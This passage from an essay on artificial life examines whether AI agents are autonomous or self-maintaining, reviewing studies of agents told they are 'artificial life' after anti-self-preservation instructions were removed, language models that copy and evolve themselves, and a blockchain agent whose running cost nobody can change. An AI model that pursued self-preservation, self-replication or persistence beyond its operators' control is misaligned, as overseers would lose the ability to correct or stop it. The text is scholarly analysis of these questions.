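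Masumori and colleagues say that this reflects what the agents were concerned with, not a stable personality. It also falls well short of self-individuation, since a newspaper's chess and gardening columns would score high too, and neither maintains itself.

The researchers acknowledge several confounds. Their starting software included instructions that the agent was an assistant with no independent goals and should not pursue self-preservation. In late April they deleted these instructions, described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world", and changed the label "assistant" to "self" in its transcripts. Spontaneous activity then rose steeply, but they cannot separate the effect of the new instructions from anything that emerged by itself. They also kept changing the system during the run, often at the agents' request, and the agents sometimes came across the project's description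 of them as artificial life. Masumori and colleagues "claim neither closure nor autopoiesis".

### Models that make copies

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) asked whether language models can reproduce and evolve. Most of the models were tiny, with about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. When given a fixed phrase, a model writes out a program that serves as its genome. An environment called "the box" runs the program, which trains a new model to write out the same text. Random errors in the writing act as mutations.

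Selection improved these models. In one population of 100 that started from a deliberately poor copier, the share of exact copies among an organism's offspring rose from 5.5 to 92 per cent in 16 generations. Hintze also tried a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, which can pass on its knowledge only by generating text for its offspring to learn from. After training on 2 billion tokens, the offspring copied the genome well, but its advantage over guessing on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's.

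Hintze compares the models to viruses because they depend on the box to run and train them, as a virus depends on a host cell. The comparison is fair. As with the earlier self-copying programs, only the line of copies depends on activity to persist. A parent's file would last just as long if it never reproduced, whereas a bacterium has to keep replacing its enzymes even if it never divides.

In one experiment, models copied their own parameters with small random changes. In 12 populations, a mutation disabled the instruction that made the changes, so the models began copying themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. They had lost an ability that Hintze's definition of life requires, but they failed the criterion of self-maintenance both before and after the mutation.

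Hintze also thinks that language models "come close" to being autopoietic, because they write code and training data for language models and exist as separate files. This is generous, because Maturana and Varela's definition requires the components a system makes to regenerate the network that made them. The code a model writes usually helps to produce some other model. Hintze grants that a model does not make its own boundary.

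### Who sets the price of existing?

The tradition's criterion can be reduced to three questions about each of these systems: what it makes, what would lapse if it did nothing, and who sets the cost of continuing. The third is easiest to answer for an agent that Suzuki (2026), in *Internalising the Identity Primitive*, built on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers check together. Each step removes 10,000 units from the agent's account, and the program blocks further steps once the balance falls to 10 million. The operator put in 12 million, enough for 200 steps. In August 2026 Suzuki permanently gave up the power to alter the programs, so even the designer can no longer change the price.

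But the charge doesn't pay for anything the agent needs. The operator's own computer does the calculations, and the operator funds the network's fees separately. Suzuki says that a stopping rule imposed from outside does not give an agent its own norms, because to have them the agent would have to produce the organization whose viability sets them.

| System | What does it make? | What would lapse if it did nothing? | Who sets the price? |
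|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Its enzymes and membrane | The cell | Its own chemistry, in its surroundings |
| Masumori and Ikegami's agents | Moves in a simulation | Their place in the simulation | The researchers |
| OpenLife agents | Notes, memories and some of their tools | Their activity, but not their files | The researchers and the companies that sell model calls |
| Hintze's models | Genomes, from which the box makes new models | The line of copies | The box |
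| Suzuki's agent | A signed record of its steps | The growth of that record | A program that nobody can now change |

The OpenLife agents' need to earn came from the payment scheme, since the allowance of 15 dollars a day removed it without changing anything else about them. Free bread, by contrast, would not remove anyone's need to eat. Somebody else setting the price is not a fatal objection, because our hunger is our own even though shops set the price of bread.

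An agent that really paid for its own operation would be a harder case. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) requires that such an agent's expected income at least equal its spending on model calls, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. The paper also points out that whoever controls the agent's computer could still shut it down, however much money it had. That alone does not count against the agent, since a predator can kill a well-fed animal. It matters more that the agent would rent everything that runs it. Its money would help keep the rented machines working, which is a real contribution to conditions it depends on, but other people would make and repair them.

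Theorists who accept sensorimotor autonomy may be more interested in OpenLife's files. The agent's notes influence its actions, which influence the notes it writes next, forming a loop a little like a network of habits. But a habit in Egbert and Barandiaran's simulated robot faded if the robot did not perform it, whereas an OpenLife agent whose account had been empty for a year could start again from the same files once somebody paid the bill.
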